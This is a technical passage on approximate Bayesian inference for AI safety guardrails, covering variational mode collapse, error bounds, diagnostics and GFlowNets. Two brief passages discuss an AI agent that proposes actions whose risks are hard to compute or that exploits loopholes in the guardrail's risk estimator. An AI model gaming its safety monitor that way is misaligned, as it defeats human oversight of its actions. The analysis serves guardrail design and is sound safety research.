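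Theory can advance on special cases, as it has for sparse linear regression, which predicts an outcome from many inputs of which only a few matter. *Provably Efficient Posterior Sampling for Sparse Linear Regression via Measure Decomposition* (2024) notes that sampling from the posterior is NP-hard in general, but gives an efficient sampler for a special case, which requires the number of measurements to grow at least in proportion to the number of inputs. Later work dropped this requirement, and *High-Magnetization Sampling at Low Temperatures* (2026) builds on that work by improving how the method scales with the number of inputs that matter.

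Another way to avoid the hardness is to start from a rough estimate of the answer. *Posterior Sampling by Combining Diffusion Models with Annealed Langevin Dynamics* (2025) observes that Gupta and colleagues' hard example becomes easy once such an estimate singles out the right string. The hardness may therefore lie only in finding the right region of a huge space. For a blurred image, a quick first reconstruction can supply the estimate. This approach helps a guardrail less, because a guardrail has to account for several distant explanations, including those that a rough estimate would exclude.

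*Efficient Approximate Posterior Sampling with Annealed Langevin Monte Carlo* (Parulekar, Rout and colleagues, 2025) instead presents an algorithm that efficiently samples from a distribution close to the posterior for a slightly blurred prior. Its samples cover all the main explanations in the paper's examples, but the blurring can give weight to an explanation that the exact prior rules out. In the one-way function example, enough blurring to make sampling easy also erases the information about s.

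*On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (Liu, 2026) analyzes decisions instead of probabilities. A decision maker has a program that simulates how each state of the world produces a signal, then sees one signal and must choose an action. An AI system whose hypotheses are programs faces much the same problem. Under the standard assumption that P ≠ PP, Liu proves that if no action is best in every state, no efficient algorithm always makes the Bayes-optimal choice.

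Suppose running a sound pump at full speed is worth 10, running a cracked one at full speed is worth 1, and low speed is always worth 5. A system that ignores all data and always chooses low speed gets at least half the best possible payoff in either state. By Liu's theorem, if P ≠ NP, no efficient deterministic algorithm can guarantee more than half after every signal and for every simulator, even when there are only two signals.

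Good average performance is sometimes computationally feasible. Liu's Monte Carlo method simulates many signals from each state and then chooses the action that did best for the observed signal. With even prior odds between the two states and 100 possible signals, about 97,000 simulations per state are enough, by Liu's formula, to get 95% of the best average payoff with 95% confidence. With 100 yes-or-no sensor readings, there are about 10³⁰ possible signals, and the formula gives about 10³³ simulations.

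Liu stresses that particular simulators may be easy to analyze, and that an algorithm may be slow in theory but fast on the cases that matter. A trained neural network might therefore approximate many useful posteriors well. But Liu also notes that someone might design signals to be hard to interpret. If a guardrail can block an AI agent's actions, the agent could have a similar incentive to propose actions whose risks are hard to compute.

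### Realizability against computation

The two assumptions behind the harm bound are hard to satisfy together, because restricting the hypotheses to make inference easier can exclude the correct one. For example, if engineers require every conditional probability to lie between 1% and 99%, Dagum and Luby's algorithm applies, but the class excludes the correct description of a safety valve that fails once in 100,000 uses. Limiting the tree-width similarly excludes a world in which many causes interact.

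Widening the class makes it more likely to contain the truth, but each additional bit of program length doubles the number of programs. The class of all programs also includes the deterministic rules and cryptographic functions used in the hardness proofs. Some methods get closer to the exact posterior over this class with more computing time, but no program can compute it exactly. Any guardrail that relies on such a class must therefore use an approximate posterior q, so the size and kind of q's errors matter.

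### Errors in the averaged probability of harm

If the total variation distance between q and the exact posterior P is ε, the average probability of harm under q differs from the average under P by at most ε. The difference is largest when a weight of ε moves from a hypothesis that makes harm certain to one that makes it impossible.

A guardrail can allow for an error of up to ε by adding ε to its estimate of the risk. With a threshold of 5% and ε = 1%, it would reject any action with an estimated risk above 4%. With a threshold of one in a million, the same ε would make it reject every action. An error of one percentage point would be excellent in most uses of statistics, but catastrophic risks require thresholds far below 1%.

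A relative error is easier to tolerate. If q gives every hypothesis at least 1/c of its exact weight, the exact average is at most c times the estimate, however small the estimate is. With c = 2 and a threshold of one in a million, the guardrail would reject actions with an estimated risk above one in two million.

### Errors in the plausible set

The plausible-set bound depends on the weight of one hypothesis, the true one. With an exact posterior, this weight stays above δ × P(truth) at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, and the engineers choose α below that floor. If q gives every hypothesis at least 1/c of its exact weight at all times, then with the same probability

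q(truth | D) ≥ P(truth | D) / c ≥ δ × P(truth) / c > α / c

The weights under q add up to one, so the plausible set computed from q with α/c in place of α contains the truth, and the harm bound still holds. In the earlier example with a floor of 0.0005, if q may be wrong by a factor of 10, α must be below 0.00005 instead of 0.0005, and the largest possible plausible set grows from about 2,000 to about 20,000 hypotheses.

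The proof uses only a limit on how far q can underestimate the weight of the true hypothesis. If q gives a harmful but false hypothesis too much weight, the guardrail may block more than it should, but the bound remains valid. If the system outputs scores that need not add up to one, and each may be wrong by a factor of c in either direction, α has to be divided by c² instead.

The guardrail also needs the probability of harm under each hypothesis in the set. If the calculated probabilities may be 1 percentage point too low, the system must add 1 point to the bound.

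Keeping c small over many observations is difficult. If a system uses each approximate posterior as the prior for the next update and loses 1% of the true hypothesis's weight every time, that weight is too low by a factor of more than 20,000 after 1,000 updates. An error of 0.01 nats per observation in the log-likelihood has the same effect.

A total variation error of at most ε also guarantees the truth some weight under q, but only if ε is smaller than the floor, δ × P(truth). The truth's weight under q is at least the floor minus ε, so α must be below that difference. With a floor of 0.0005 and an ε of 0.0002, α must be below 0.0003. For a 100-bit hypothesis, the floor is 4 × 10⁻³², and no realistic approximation is that accurate.

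### The cost of deleting a hypothesis

Approximation methods usually measure their error by KL divergence, and the two directions treat a missing hypothesis very differently. Suppose the true hypothesis has a posterior weight w of 0.001 and predicts a 20% chance of harm. All the others predict 0.1%. An approximate posterior deletes the true hypothesis and scales up the rest to fill the gap, so q(h) = P(h | D) / (1 − w) for every remaining h. Its divergence from the exact posterior is

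KL(q ‖ P) = Σ q(h) × ln(q(h) / P(h | D)) = −ln(1 − w) ≈ 0.001

The logarithm is the same for every remaining hypothesis, and the deleted one has no weight in the average, so the error is only a thousandth of a nat. The average probability of harm also hardly changes, from 0.12% to 0.10%. But with α = 0.0005, the harm bound falls from 20% to 0.1%.

The divergence in the other direction, KL(P ‖ q), is infinite. It averages over P, which still gives the deleted hypothesis probability 0.001, while q gives it zero. The term for that hypothesis therefore contains log(0.001/0).

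The table compares the measures. Here κ is the KL divergence in nats, and w is again the exact posterior weight of the true hypothesis.

| Measure of error | Average probability of harm | Weight of the true hypothesis | Cost of deleting a hypothesis of weight 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation ε | Off by at most ε | Falls by at most ε | 0.001 |
| KL(q ‖ P) = κ | Off by at most √(κ/2) | Can fall to zero once κ reaches about w | 0.001 nats |
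| KL(P ‖ q) = κ | Off by at most √(κ/2) | Keeps at least a fraction e^(−1 − κ/w) | Infinite |
| Underestimates by at most a factor c | At most c times the estimate | Falls by at most a factor c | Infinite |

The limit √(κ/2) comes from Pinsker's inequality, which bounds total variation in terms of KL divergence. Even an error of 0.001 nats allows the average to be wrong by up to 2.2 percentage points.

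A finite KL(P ‖ q) rules out complete deletion, but this may not be enough. If KL(P ‖ q) is 0.01 and the truth has a weight of 0.001, q can understate that weight by a factor of nearly 60,000. The truth would then drop out of the plausible set at any usual value of α. Whichever divergence is used, it has to be small compared with the truth's weight to protect the truth.

Huggins and colleagues give examples of the same problem with continuous distributions. If q is a standard normal distribution and P is a t-distribution with two degrees of freedom, which has much heavier tails, KL(q ‖ P) is only about 0.12 nats. The variance is 1 under q and infinite under P. If values above 5 are harmful, the probability of harm is about 1.9% under P but only 3 in 10 million under q. They also show that with a divergence of 5 nats, the mean can be wrong by 148 of the approximation's standard deviations.

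KL(q ‖ P) is popular because methods such as variational inference can minimize it without computing P(D) or sampling from P. This is possible because the divergence is an average over q, which is also why it penalizes q so little for leaving out hypotheses.

### Checking the error without the exact posterior

A guardrail needs a limit on how far q underestimates any hypothesis that might be true. This is often easy to check for a hypothesis the system has already found. If the system can calculate the hypothesis's likelihood, it can multiply this by the prior and divide by the sum of these products over all the hypotheses it has found. That sum is at most P(D), so the result is an upper limit on the exact posterior weight, and the system can check that q is not too far below it.

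The check gives no information about hypotheses the system has not found. In the deletion example, samples from q never include the missing hypothesis. For every hypothesis they do include, prior times likelihood is the same multiple of q, as it would be if q were correct. No test that uses only those samples and their weights can distinguish this q from an exact posterior over a smaller class.

Huggins and colleagues propose a different check, the Fisher distance, which compares the slopes of the log-densities of the exact and approximate posteriors. P(D) is a constant, so it doesn't affect the slope. They prove that a small Fisher distance implies accurate means and variances if the approximate posterior has a suitable shape, such as a single well-behaved peak.

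Parulekar and colleagues show that when a posterior has several widely separated peaks, its slopes give almost no information about each peak's weight. Suppose a posterior consists of two bell curves with standard deviation 1 and centers 20 units apart. Raising the second curve's weight from 0.1% to 50% gives a new posterior whose squared Fisher distance from the original is below 10⁻¹⁸. Rival explanations of the same data often form separate peaks like these, so an accurate fit within each peak would not show that the weights are right.

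Engineers can also test an inference method on simulated problems where they know the true hypothesis. If they draw the hypotheses from the prior, a hypothesis with a prior weight of 10⁻³⁰ will practically never come up, so the tests measure average accuracy on more common cases.

A system can find dangerous hypotheses more easily if it samples hypotheses in proportion to their posterior weight times their probability of harm. In the deletion example, the true hypothesis would then make up about 17% of exact samples, compared with 0.1% under the ordinary posterior. The system would need fewer samples, but the new distribution can be as hard to sample from as the original posterior.

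Bengio and colleagues leave open how to correct conservatively for estimation errors. They are particularly concerned that the agent proposing actions might learn to exploit loopholes in the risk estimator. With an exact posterior, the harm bound covers all actions at once, so the agent gains nothing by proposing more of them. If a learned estimator badly understates the risk of one action in 10,000, an agent that considers 10,000 independent candidates has a 63% chance of finding at least one such action.

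## Variational approximation

Variational inference chooses, from a family of distributions that a computer can handle, the distribution q nearest to the exact posterior P. Distance is usually measured by KL(q ‖ P), which increases very little when q omits a hypothesis of small posterior weight. Yang, Pati and Bhattacharya (2017), in *α-Variational Inference with Statistical Guarantees*, note that in many applications variational inference is orders of magnitude faster than Markov chain Monte Carlo at the same accuracy. Unlike Markov chain Monte Carlo, it has no general guarantee of approaching the exact posterior with more computing time.

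### The evidence lower bound

A system can't calculate KL(q ‖ P) directly, because the exact posterior contains the unknown constant P(D). Variational inference avoids the problem with an identity that follows from Bayes' rule:

ln P(D) = ELBO(q) + KL(q ‖ P)

ELBO(q) = Σ q(h) × ln [P(h) × P(D | h) / q(h)]

ELBO stands for *evidence lower bound*, where the evidence is P(D). The left-hand side doesn't depend on q, so any change to q that raises the ELBO lowers the divergence by the same amount. The ELBO contains only the prior, the likelihood and q, and a system can estimate it by sampling from q.

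For the pump after five runs, ln P(D) is −4.04. If q gives the cracked shaft zero probability and rescales the other two weights, the ELBO is −4.35, so the divergence is 0.31 nats. In a large model, engineers would see only the −4.35 and couldn't tell how much of it was approximation error. For this reason, Yao, Vehtari and colleagues consider the ELBO almost useless for judging an approximation (*Yes, but Did It Work?*, 2018).

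The most common choice is the *mean-field* family, which treats the unknowns as independent. Each member is a product of one distribution per unknown, q₁(θ₁) × q₂(θ₂) × …, so a distribution over 300 yes-or-no unknowns takes 300 numbers to specify instead of about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

### How a harmful explanation disappears

Suppose the engineers don't know whether the pump's shaft is cracked or whether its vibration sensor is loose. A loose sensor exaggerates vibration. The readings so far are moderately high, which fits a sound shaft with a loose sensor or a cracked shaft with a tight one. The other two combinations would have given much lower or much higher readings. The table compares an exact posterior with its best mean-field approximation.

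| Shaft | Sensor | Exact posterior | Mean-field approximation | Pump bursts at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Loose | 0.8998 | 0.9998 | 0.1% |
| Cracked | Tight | 0.1000 | 0.00000001 | 20% |
| Cracked | Loose | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 20% |
| Sound | Tight | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.1% |

Each of the two good explanations is a *mode*, a separate peak of the posterior. A mean-field distribution can't cover both because it treats the variables as independent. If it gave a crack a 10% chance and a tight sensor a 10% chance, it would give a cracked shaft with a loose sensor a 9% chance. The exact probability is 0.01%, and KL(q ‖ P) heavily penalizes weight where P has almost none. Dropping the smaller mode results in a divergence of only about −ln 0.9, or 0.105 nats.

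The average probability of a burst falls from 2.1% to 0.1%. With α = 0.0005, the plausible set computed from q contains no combination with a cracked shaft, so the harm bound falls from 20% to 0.1%. The approximation understates the weight of the second explanation by a factor of about eight million.

Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz (2025), in *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference*, prove that if two modes of the posterior are far enough apart in at least two unknowns, every optimal mean-field approximation puts nearly all its weight on one of them. A better optimization algorithm therefore can't recover the other mode.

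When the modes don't overlap and the unknowns are independent within each, mean-field inference keeps the mode with more weight. Otherwise, the shapes of the modes also matter. Suppose the harmful mode has 60% of the weight, but correlations within it add 0.5 nats of KL divergence, while the harmless mode can be matched exactly. The total divergence is then 0.5 − ln 0.6 = 1.01 nats for an approximation fitted to the harmful mode and −ln 0.4 = 0.92 nats for one fitted to the harmless mode, so mean-field inference would discard the more probable explanation.

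Sheng and colleagues propose rotating the coordinates so that the two modes differ along only one axis, which lets a product of independent distributions represent both. They leave a general remedy for more than two modes to future work.

A richer family, such as mixtures of normal distributions, can represent several modes, but the search may still find only one of them. *Annealing in variational inference mitigates mode collapse* (2026) studies a remedy that first fits a flattened version of the posterior, whose modes are typically connected, and then gradually restores the posterior's original shape. For a mixture of two normal distributions, the paper proves that restoring the shape on a suitable schedule avoids mode collapse.

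Minimizing KL(P ‖ q) instead would heavily penalize dropping a mode. But as *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference* (2024) points out, estimating that divergence requires samples from the exact posterior, which the system lacks.

### Wrong variances within a mode

Even when the posterior has a single mode, mean-field inference misjudges uncertainty if the unknowns are correlated. Suppose the exact posterior for two unknowns is normal, with variance 1 for each and a correlation of 0.9. The best mean-field approximation gives each a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. If harm occurs when the first unknown is more than 3 above its mean, the exact probability of harm is 0.13%, but the approximation gives about 3 in a trillion.

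Mean-field inference can also overestimate variance, as the title of *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) indicates. In the same example, the approximation gives a variance of 0.38 for both the difference between the two unknowns and their sum, while the exact variances are 0.2 and 3.8 respectively. Whether mean-field inference makes a guardrail too cautious or too permissive therefore depends on how the unknowns affect harm.

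One response is to fit the approximation to the decision it will inform. *Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making* (2022) gives the example of an operator who must shut down a nuclear reactor if its temperature has passed the meltdown point. A normal approximation misses the small probability of a meltdown, so the operator leaves the reactor running. A method that accounts for how bad each mistake would be fits the posterior poorly overall but captures the dangerous tail, so the operator shuts the reactor down.

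### Small divergences with large errors

KL divergence depends on the probabilities of hypotheses, not on the distance between them. Suppose a posterior puts 99% of its weight on values near zero, with a standard deviation of 1, and 1% on a value of one million. An approximation that drops the second part has a KL divergence of only 0.01 nats from the posterior, but its mean is off by 10,000.

Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues show in *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds* (2020) that this can happen even with single-peaked distributions. Using Weibull distributions, whose tails can be very heavy, they construct pairs with KL(q ‖ P) below 0.9 whose means differ by arbitrarily many standard deviations of the exact distribution P. They add that divergences in practice can easily range from 1 to nearly 500.

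A small divergence does limit the error in the mean if the exact variance is known. In their 2018 paper, Huggins and colleagues prove that for κ = KL(q ‖ P) below 1,

(error in the mean)² ≤ (variance of q + variance of P) × κ / (1 − κ)

The example with the distant value nearly reaches this limit. But a system that has only q can't determine the variance of P, which can be infinite even when κ is small, as in the earlier t-distribution example.

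The 2020 paper therefore derives limits that a system can compute. They use the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how much probability has to move and how far. If this distance (in its second-order version) is at most ε, the mean and each standard deviation are wrong by at most ε. The main bound is

distance ≤ C × (exp(D₂) − 1)^(1/4)

D₂ ≤ 2 × (CUBO − ELBO)

Here C depends on how widely q is spread, and D₂ is a divergence that averages the ratio P/q over P. The CUBO is an upper bound on ln P(D), so the unknown constant ln P(D) lies between the ELBO and the CUBO. The bound requires q to have finite fourth moments and to give some probability to every region where P does. It is useful only if D₂ is also finite.

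Huggins and colleagues tried the method on a standard model of treatment effects in eight schools, where the natural scale is about 10. With a good choice of variables, the bound was 15 and the actual error in the mean was 0.14. With a poor choice, the bound was 983, which correctly indicated that the approximation was unreliable. In a small regression problem where the approximating family allowed correlations, the bound was 0.39 and the error was 0.01.

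These bounds can be useful for averages of quantities that change gradually from one hypothesis to the next. They don't guarantee that the approximation keeps the right hypotheses in the plausible set, because moving a weight of 0.001 over a distance of 1 adds only 0.001 to the 1-Wasserstein distance. The approximation can therefore remove all of a hypothesis's weight and still satisfy even the best of the bounds above.

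### Concentration around the truth

Theoretical results are more encouraging for realizable problems with independent data. Yang and colleagues prove that estimates from variational posteriors converge to the true parameters at the best possible rate in many common models. *Convergence Rates of Variational Posterior Distributions* (2017) derives similar rates for whole distributions, and *Convergence Rates of Empirical Bayes Posterior Distributions* (2020) explains that the conditions are almost the same as for exact posteriors. The variational family must also contain a good enough approximation to the exact posterior, or the variational posterior may converge more slowly.

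The ELBO produces this concentration because it penalizes weight on hypotheses that fit badly. If q puts 1% of its weight on a hypothesis that fits 0.1 nats per observation worse than the truth, this lowers the ELBO by about 10 nats after 10,000 observations, so moving that weight closer to the truth nearly always raises the ELBO.

The concentration theorems set an upper limit on how much weight q puts far from the truth, but no lower limit, so a distribution that put all its weight on a single good estimate would also satisfy them. Yang and colleagues warn that the shape of q near the truth can be far from that of the exact posterior. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, both distributions narrow in proportion to 1/√n as the number of observations n grows, but the approximate standard deviation stays at 44% of the exact one. Three exact standard deviations therefore always equal almost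 seven approximate ones, and the approximate probability of exceeding that level remains too low by the same factor of several hundred million.

Posterior concentration also doesn't help when the data can't distinguish the true explanation from another. If every future reading fits a loose sensor and a cracked shaft equally well, the exact posterior keeps both explanations indefinitely, but a mean-field approximation can drop either one.

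### Sparse Gaussian processes

A small divergence does guarantee accurate means and variances in one important case, the sparse approximation of Gaussian processes. Exact calculations with a Gaussian process take time proportional to N³, where N is the number of observations. Sparse methods summarize the observations with a smaller number M of *inducing variables*, such as the function's values at chosen inputs, and the resulting approximation is also a Gaussian process.

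Burt, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2020), in *Convergence of Sparse Variational Inference in Gaussian Processes Regression*, prove that if 2 × KL(q ‖ P) is at most γ, and γ is at most 0.2, then at every input

error in the mean ≤ √γ × exact standard deviation

relative error in the variance < √(3γ)

With a divergence of 0.005, γ is 0.01, so the approximate mean is within a tenth of a standard deviation of the exact mean, and the variance is within about 17%. A SafeOpt-style safety limit could allow for these errors by using a larger multiplier. A limit 2.31 approximate standard deviations below the approximate mean is guaranteed to be no higher than one two exact standard deviations below the exact mean. The theoretically valid multiplier of 13.7 in the earlier example would increase to 15.2.

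The guarantee is possible because both distributions are normal at each input, so neither can have a second mode or a heavy tail. Burt and colleagues also describe computable upper bounds on ln P(D). Subtracting the ELBO from such a bound gives an upper bound on the divergence.

The number of inducing variables needed depends on the kernel and the number of inputs. For the squared exponential kernel, which describes very smooth functions, and normally distributed inputs, (ln N)^d inducing variables are enough, up to a constant factor, where N is the number of observations and d is the number of inputs. With a million observations, (ln N)^d is about 14 for one input and 2,600 for three. For ten inputs, it is about 250 billion, far more than the number of observations. The theorem compares q only with the exact posterior, so the corrected safety limit is valid only if the original one was.

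### Checks that use samples from q

For a general model, the most widely used check is the k̂ ("k-hat") diagnostic of Yao and colleagues. It draws hypotheses from q and calculates a ratio for each:

r = P(h) × P(D | h) / q(h)

If q were exact, every ratio would equal P(D). A few very large ratios suggest that q gives too little weight to some good hypotheses. The method fits a curve to the largest ratios, and k̂ describes the curve's shape. Yao and colleagues consider q close enough if k̂ is below 0.5, imperfect but usable if k̂ is between 0.5 and 0.7, and unreliable above that. The ratios can also serve as weights to correct averages computed from q, a technique called importance sampling.

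A low k̂ mainly shows that this correction will work well. In the regression example from Huggins and colleagues, a mean-field approximation had a k̂ of 0.34 even though it completely missed the correlation between the two unknowns. *Variational Inference for Acceleration of SN Ia Photometric Distance Estimation with BayeSN* (2024), which studied exploding stars, found that k̂ did not effectively indicate the quality of its distance estimates. It also notes that k̂ works less well as the number of parameters grows.

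The more serious limitation is that k̂, like every check that uses only samples from q, can't detect a hypothesis that q never produces. In the shaft and sensor example, a system that draws 10,000 samples from the mean-field approximation has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of drawing the cracked shaft with the tight sensor even once. The ratios for the other three combinations are almost identical, so k̂ would give no warning.

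The computable error bounds can fail in the same way when their inputs are estimated wrongly, even though the theorem behind them is correct. The true value of D₂ in this example is about 13.6, but the system would estimate both the CUBO and the ELBO from nearly constant ratios, so the estimated difference between them would be close to zero.

Yao and colleagues' second check simulates data from hypotheses drawn from the prior and tests whether the approximation tends to err in one direction. They warn that passing it gives no evidence that the approximation is accurate on real data that the model describes badly. Restarting the search from many points is a simple but inconclusive way to look for missing modes.

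### A closer fit to a wrong model

Wang and Blei (2019), in *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification*, prove that for smooth models with a fixed number of parameters, the exact and variational posteriors converge to the same closest hypothesis even when the model is wrong. As data accumulate, the difference between the two posteriors' predictions vanishes, but the error from misspecification remains.

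More computation therefore can't correct a harm bound that is wrong because of the hypothesis class, as with the pump's loose coupling.

With limited data, a closer approximation can give worse results. For example, if the exact posterior of a wrong model is twice as wide as it should be and a mean-field approximation halves its width, the two errors cancel. Wang and Blei conclude that neither the exact nor the mean-field posterior reliably measures uncertainty under misspecification. McLatchie and Sharrock note that Bayesian predictions are optimal when the model matches the process that produced the data, so without that match, a closer approximation to the exact posterior does not necessarily improve predictions.

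### Bayesian neural networks under distribution shift

A *Bayesian neural network* has a posterior over its weights and averages the predictions of many weight settings. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a computationally intensive but unusually accurate sampling method, to approximate these posteriors closely. The resulting networks outperformed ordinary ones on data like the training data but were less robust when the data changed.

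In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) investigated why. A Bayesian neural network with a nearly exact posterior classified 44% of heavily pixelated images correctly, while a single conventionally trained network classified 69% correctly. On normal images, the Bayesian neural network was more accurate by over five percentage points.

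Their explanation starts with images of handwritten digits, whose corner pixels are always black. A black pixel has the value zero, so its weights never affect a prediction during training, and their posterior is the same as their prior. If noise later brightens the corners, the Bayesian network multiplies those pixels by random weights. A conventionally trained network ignores the corners because training pushes unused weights toward zero. The researchers show that other linear patterns in the training data have the same effect, and they improve robustness with a prior that keeps such weights small.

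Izmailov and colleagues point out that the Bayesian model contained a good solution, because the conventional network had found one. The posterior was spread over many solutions because they fit the data about equally well. A guardrail facing an untried action is in the same situation. Ignoring the corners worked well because they contained only noise, but it would be dangerous if a bright corner were a warning light. The nearly exact posterior's lower average accuracy is therefore weak evidence that crude approximations are safer, but it does show that such a posterior depends heavily on the prior wherever the data are uninformative.

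A second comparison, from *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Sheinkman and Wade, 2025), is harder to interpret. It used small networks fitted to a simulated curve. Mean-field inference measured uncertainty better overall than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, whose intervals contained almost none of the true values outside the training range. Sheinkman and Wade suggest that the sampler may have failed to move between modes, in which case its output was not close to the exact posterior. Mean-field inference also failed in very wide networks with a sigmoid activation function, where it returned the prior's predictions regardless of the data.

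The *cold posterior effect* occurs when a Bayesian neural network predicts better after its posterior is artificially sharpened. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, compared several approximation methods and four priors on three image datasets. The effect varied with the method and was pronounced for mean-field inference, while the choice of prior made little difference. One explanation they cite is that mean-field inference can overestimate predictive variance, which sharpening offsets.

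They recommend tuning the sharpness on validation data, which is sensible for average accuracy but risky for a guardrail. Sharpening raises the posterior to the power 1/T, with temperature T below 1, so it has the opposite effect to the lower learning rates proposed for misspecified models. At T = 0.1, odds of 9 to 1 against a harmful explanation become about 3.5 billion to 1.

Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest recent evidence in favor of better posterior coverage in *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*. They trained networks to recognize sleep stages in mice and tested nine approximation methods on five datasets from other laboratories, genotypes or species. The table shows the average score on these datasets, where 100 is perfect and each sleep stage counts equally.

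| Method | First network design | Second network design |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 76.0 | 77.1 |
| Mean-field inference | 79.6 | 77.4 |
| Average of ten independently trained networks | 82.1 | 79.7 |

Mean-field inference also gave better probabilities than a single network on the shifted data, but worse probabilities on data like the training set. Methods that combined several independently trained networks did best overall, which suggests that covering more modes helps when conditions change. But these scores measure average performance, and ten networks are too few to represent rare hypotheses. Even if training found each hypothesis in proportion to its posterior weight, all ten networks would miss a hypothesis with 1% of the weight about 90% of the time.

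## Amortized approximation with neural networks

Variational inference and Markov chain methods both start over for each new data set. A guardrail has to update its estimates before every action and may not have time for either. *Amortized inference* does most of the computation in advance. Engineers train a neural network once, and it then outputs an approximate posterior directly from new data, almost instantly. But the network doesn't refine its answer for each data set, so its accuracy depends on how closely the training examples resembled the new data.

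### Learning a posterior from simulations

The most common version is *neural posterior estimation*. Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues (2026) describe it in *BayesFlow 2*, a guide to their software library. It has four steps:

1. Draw a hypothesis h from the prior.
2. Simulate a data set D from that hypothesis.
3. Repeat this many times, and train a network that takes D and outputs a distribution q(h | D). Training raises the average of ln q(h | D) over the simulated pairs.
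4. Give the real data to the trained network, which returns q in a single pass.

Of 100,000 simulated pumps, about 1,750 would trip the sensor on exactly the first and fourth of five runs. About 460 of these, or 26%, would have a cracked shaft, which matches the exact posterior weight. A network that predicts the fault from the readings as well as possible must therefore output the posterior. Training the network requires only a simulator, so the method also works for hypotheses whose likelihoods nobody can calculate.

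The average loss, with the sign reversed so that lower is better, is

average loss = Σ P(D) × KL(P(· | D) ‖ q(· | D)) + constant

The sum is over all possible data sets, and P(D) is the probability that the simulator produces D. Unlike the usual variational objective, this loss puts the exact posterior first in the divergence, so it heavily penalizes giving very little probability to a hypothesis that the exact posterior supports.

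However, the loss controls the error only on average over simulated data. If training reduces the average divergence to 0.001 nats, the divergence can still be 10 nats for a data set that appears in one simulation in 10,000. The loss sets no limit on the divergence for data that the simulator never produces.

A finite number of simulations weakens the control further. A hypothesis with a prior weight of one in a million has a 90% chance of not appearing in 100,000 simulations. In that case, training does not penalize a network for giving the hypothesis no weight, even on data that strongly favor it.

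Kelly, Frazier and colleagues (2026), in *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators*, analyze the error for a single data set. They define the *amortization gap* as the difference between the network's loss on the observed data and the lowest loss that any setting of its weights could achieve there. Part of the gap is estimation error, which grows when few simulations resemble the observed data. The rest is extrapolation error, which arises when the data lie outside the simulator's range. They prove a bound on the estimation error that depends on the distance between the simulated and observed data, but they have no bound on the extrapolation error.

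Broad priors increase the estimation error. Kelly and colleagues cite a detailed model of a brain cell in which 99.98% of the simulations drawn from the prior contained undefined features. A hypothesis class wide enough to contain the truth would similarly spread its simulations over many kinds of data, so fewer would resemble the real data.

### Generative flow networks

A network can't have a separate output for every possible program or causal diagram, so Bengio and colleagues propose a *generative flow network*, or GFlowNet, for posteriors over such discrete hypotheses. It builds a hypothesis piece by piece, sampling each piece with probabilities that depend on the pieces already chosen. *Bayesian learning of Causal Structure and Mechanisms with GFlowNets and Variational Bayes* (2022) applies GFlowNets to causal models.

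The method treats probability like water that enters at an empty starting state and runs through partly built hypotheses to finished ones. Each finished hypothesis has a *reward*, R(h) = P(h) × P(D | h), which a computer can calculate without knowing P(D). The flow must satisfy two conditions:

- At every partly built hypothesis, the inflow equals the outflow.
- At every finished hypothesis, the inflow equals R(h).

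If both conditions hold and the network chooses each next piece in proportion to the flow, it produces each hypothesis with probability R(h)/Z, where Z is the total flow. The rewards add up to P(D), so Z = P(D) and this probability is the exact posterior.

In the shaft and sensor example, the network might choose the shaft's state first. About 10% of the flow goes to a cracked shaft, and 99.9% of that continues to a tight sensor. The second choice can depend on the first, so the network can represent both good explanations, which a mean-field approximation could not do.

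One popular training method, *trajectory balance*, uses the loss

loss(τ) = ½ × [ln (Ẑ × F(τ)) − ln (R(h) × B(τ))]²

Here τ is a sequence of choices that ends in h, F(τ) is the probability of making those choices, and B(τ) is the probability of undoing them in reverse order, starting from h. Ẑ is the network's estimate of Z. If the loss is zero for every sequence, the network samples from the exact posterior.

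*Convergences guarantees of GFlowNets* points out that gradient-based training never meets such conditions exactly. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, therefore bound the error that remains at a positive loss. For trajectory balance, their theorem implies

KL(q ‖ P) + KL(P ‖ q) ≤ 2 × √(2 × C × average loss)

The coverage factor C is large when the mismatch between q and P is concentrated on sequences that training rarely samples. With an average loss of 0.0001, the bound is 0.028 nats if C is 1 and 2.8 nats if C is 10,000. If training never samples some of the mismatched sequences, C is infinite and the bound provides no guarantee.

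Suppose training samples only sequences that begin with a sound shaft. The network can then reach almost zero loss on every sampled sequence by setting Ẑ to 90% of P(D) and giving the cracked shaft, the harmful explanation, almost no probability. If the network generates its own training sequences, it will hardly ever produce one that reveals the mistake. Developers add random exploration to prevent this, but *Avoid What You Know* (2026) illustrates how a network trained with a common form of exploration can still oversample a region it already fits well and misrepresent other probable regions.

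Better coverage doesn't always solve the problem, because some networks can't represent the required flow. Hu and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T training steps, but only down to a floor that depends on the network's design. *When do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?* (da Silva, Alves and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that generate graphs and shows that the limits of a standard architecture determine which distributions it can approximate. An earlier workshop paper, *Analyzing GFlowNets* (Silva, 2024), describes simple cases where the network can't achieve balance and shows that giving it a richer input avoids them.

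Even the bound of 0.028 nats would not keep a true hypothesis with a posterior weight of 0.001 in the plausible set, because the divergence must be small compared with that weight.

A guardrail that needs only the average probability of harm across hypotheses could use a second network trained to predict it. *The GFlowNets and Amortized Marginalization Tutorial* describes the general technique. For each training action, the system samples a hypothesis, calculates the probability of harm under it, and trains the network to minimize the squared error of its prediction. The prediction that minimizes this error is the exact average. But if an action accounts for one in 10,000 training examples and the network understates its risk by 50 percentage points, this adds only 0.000025 to the average squared error.

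### Data unlike the simulations

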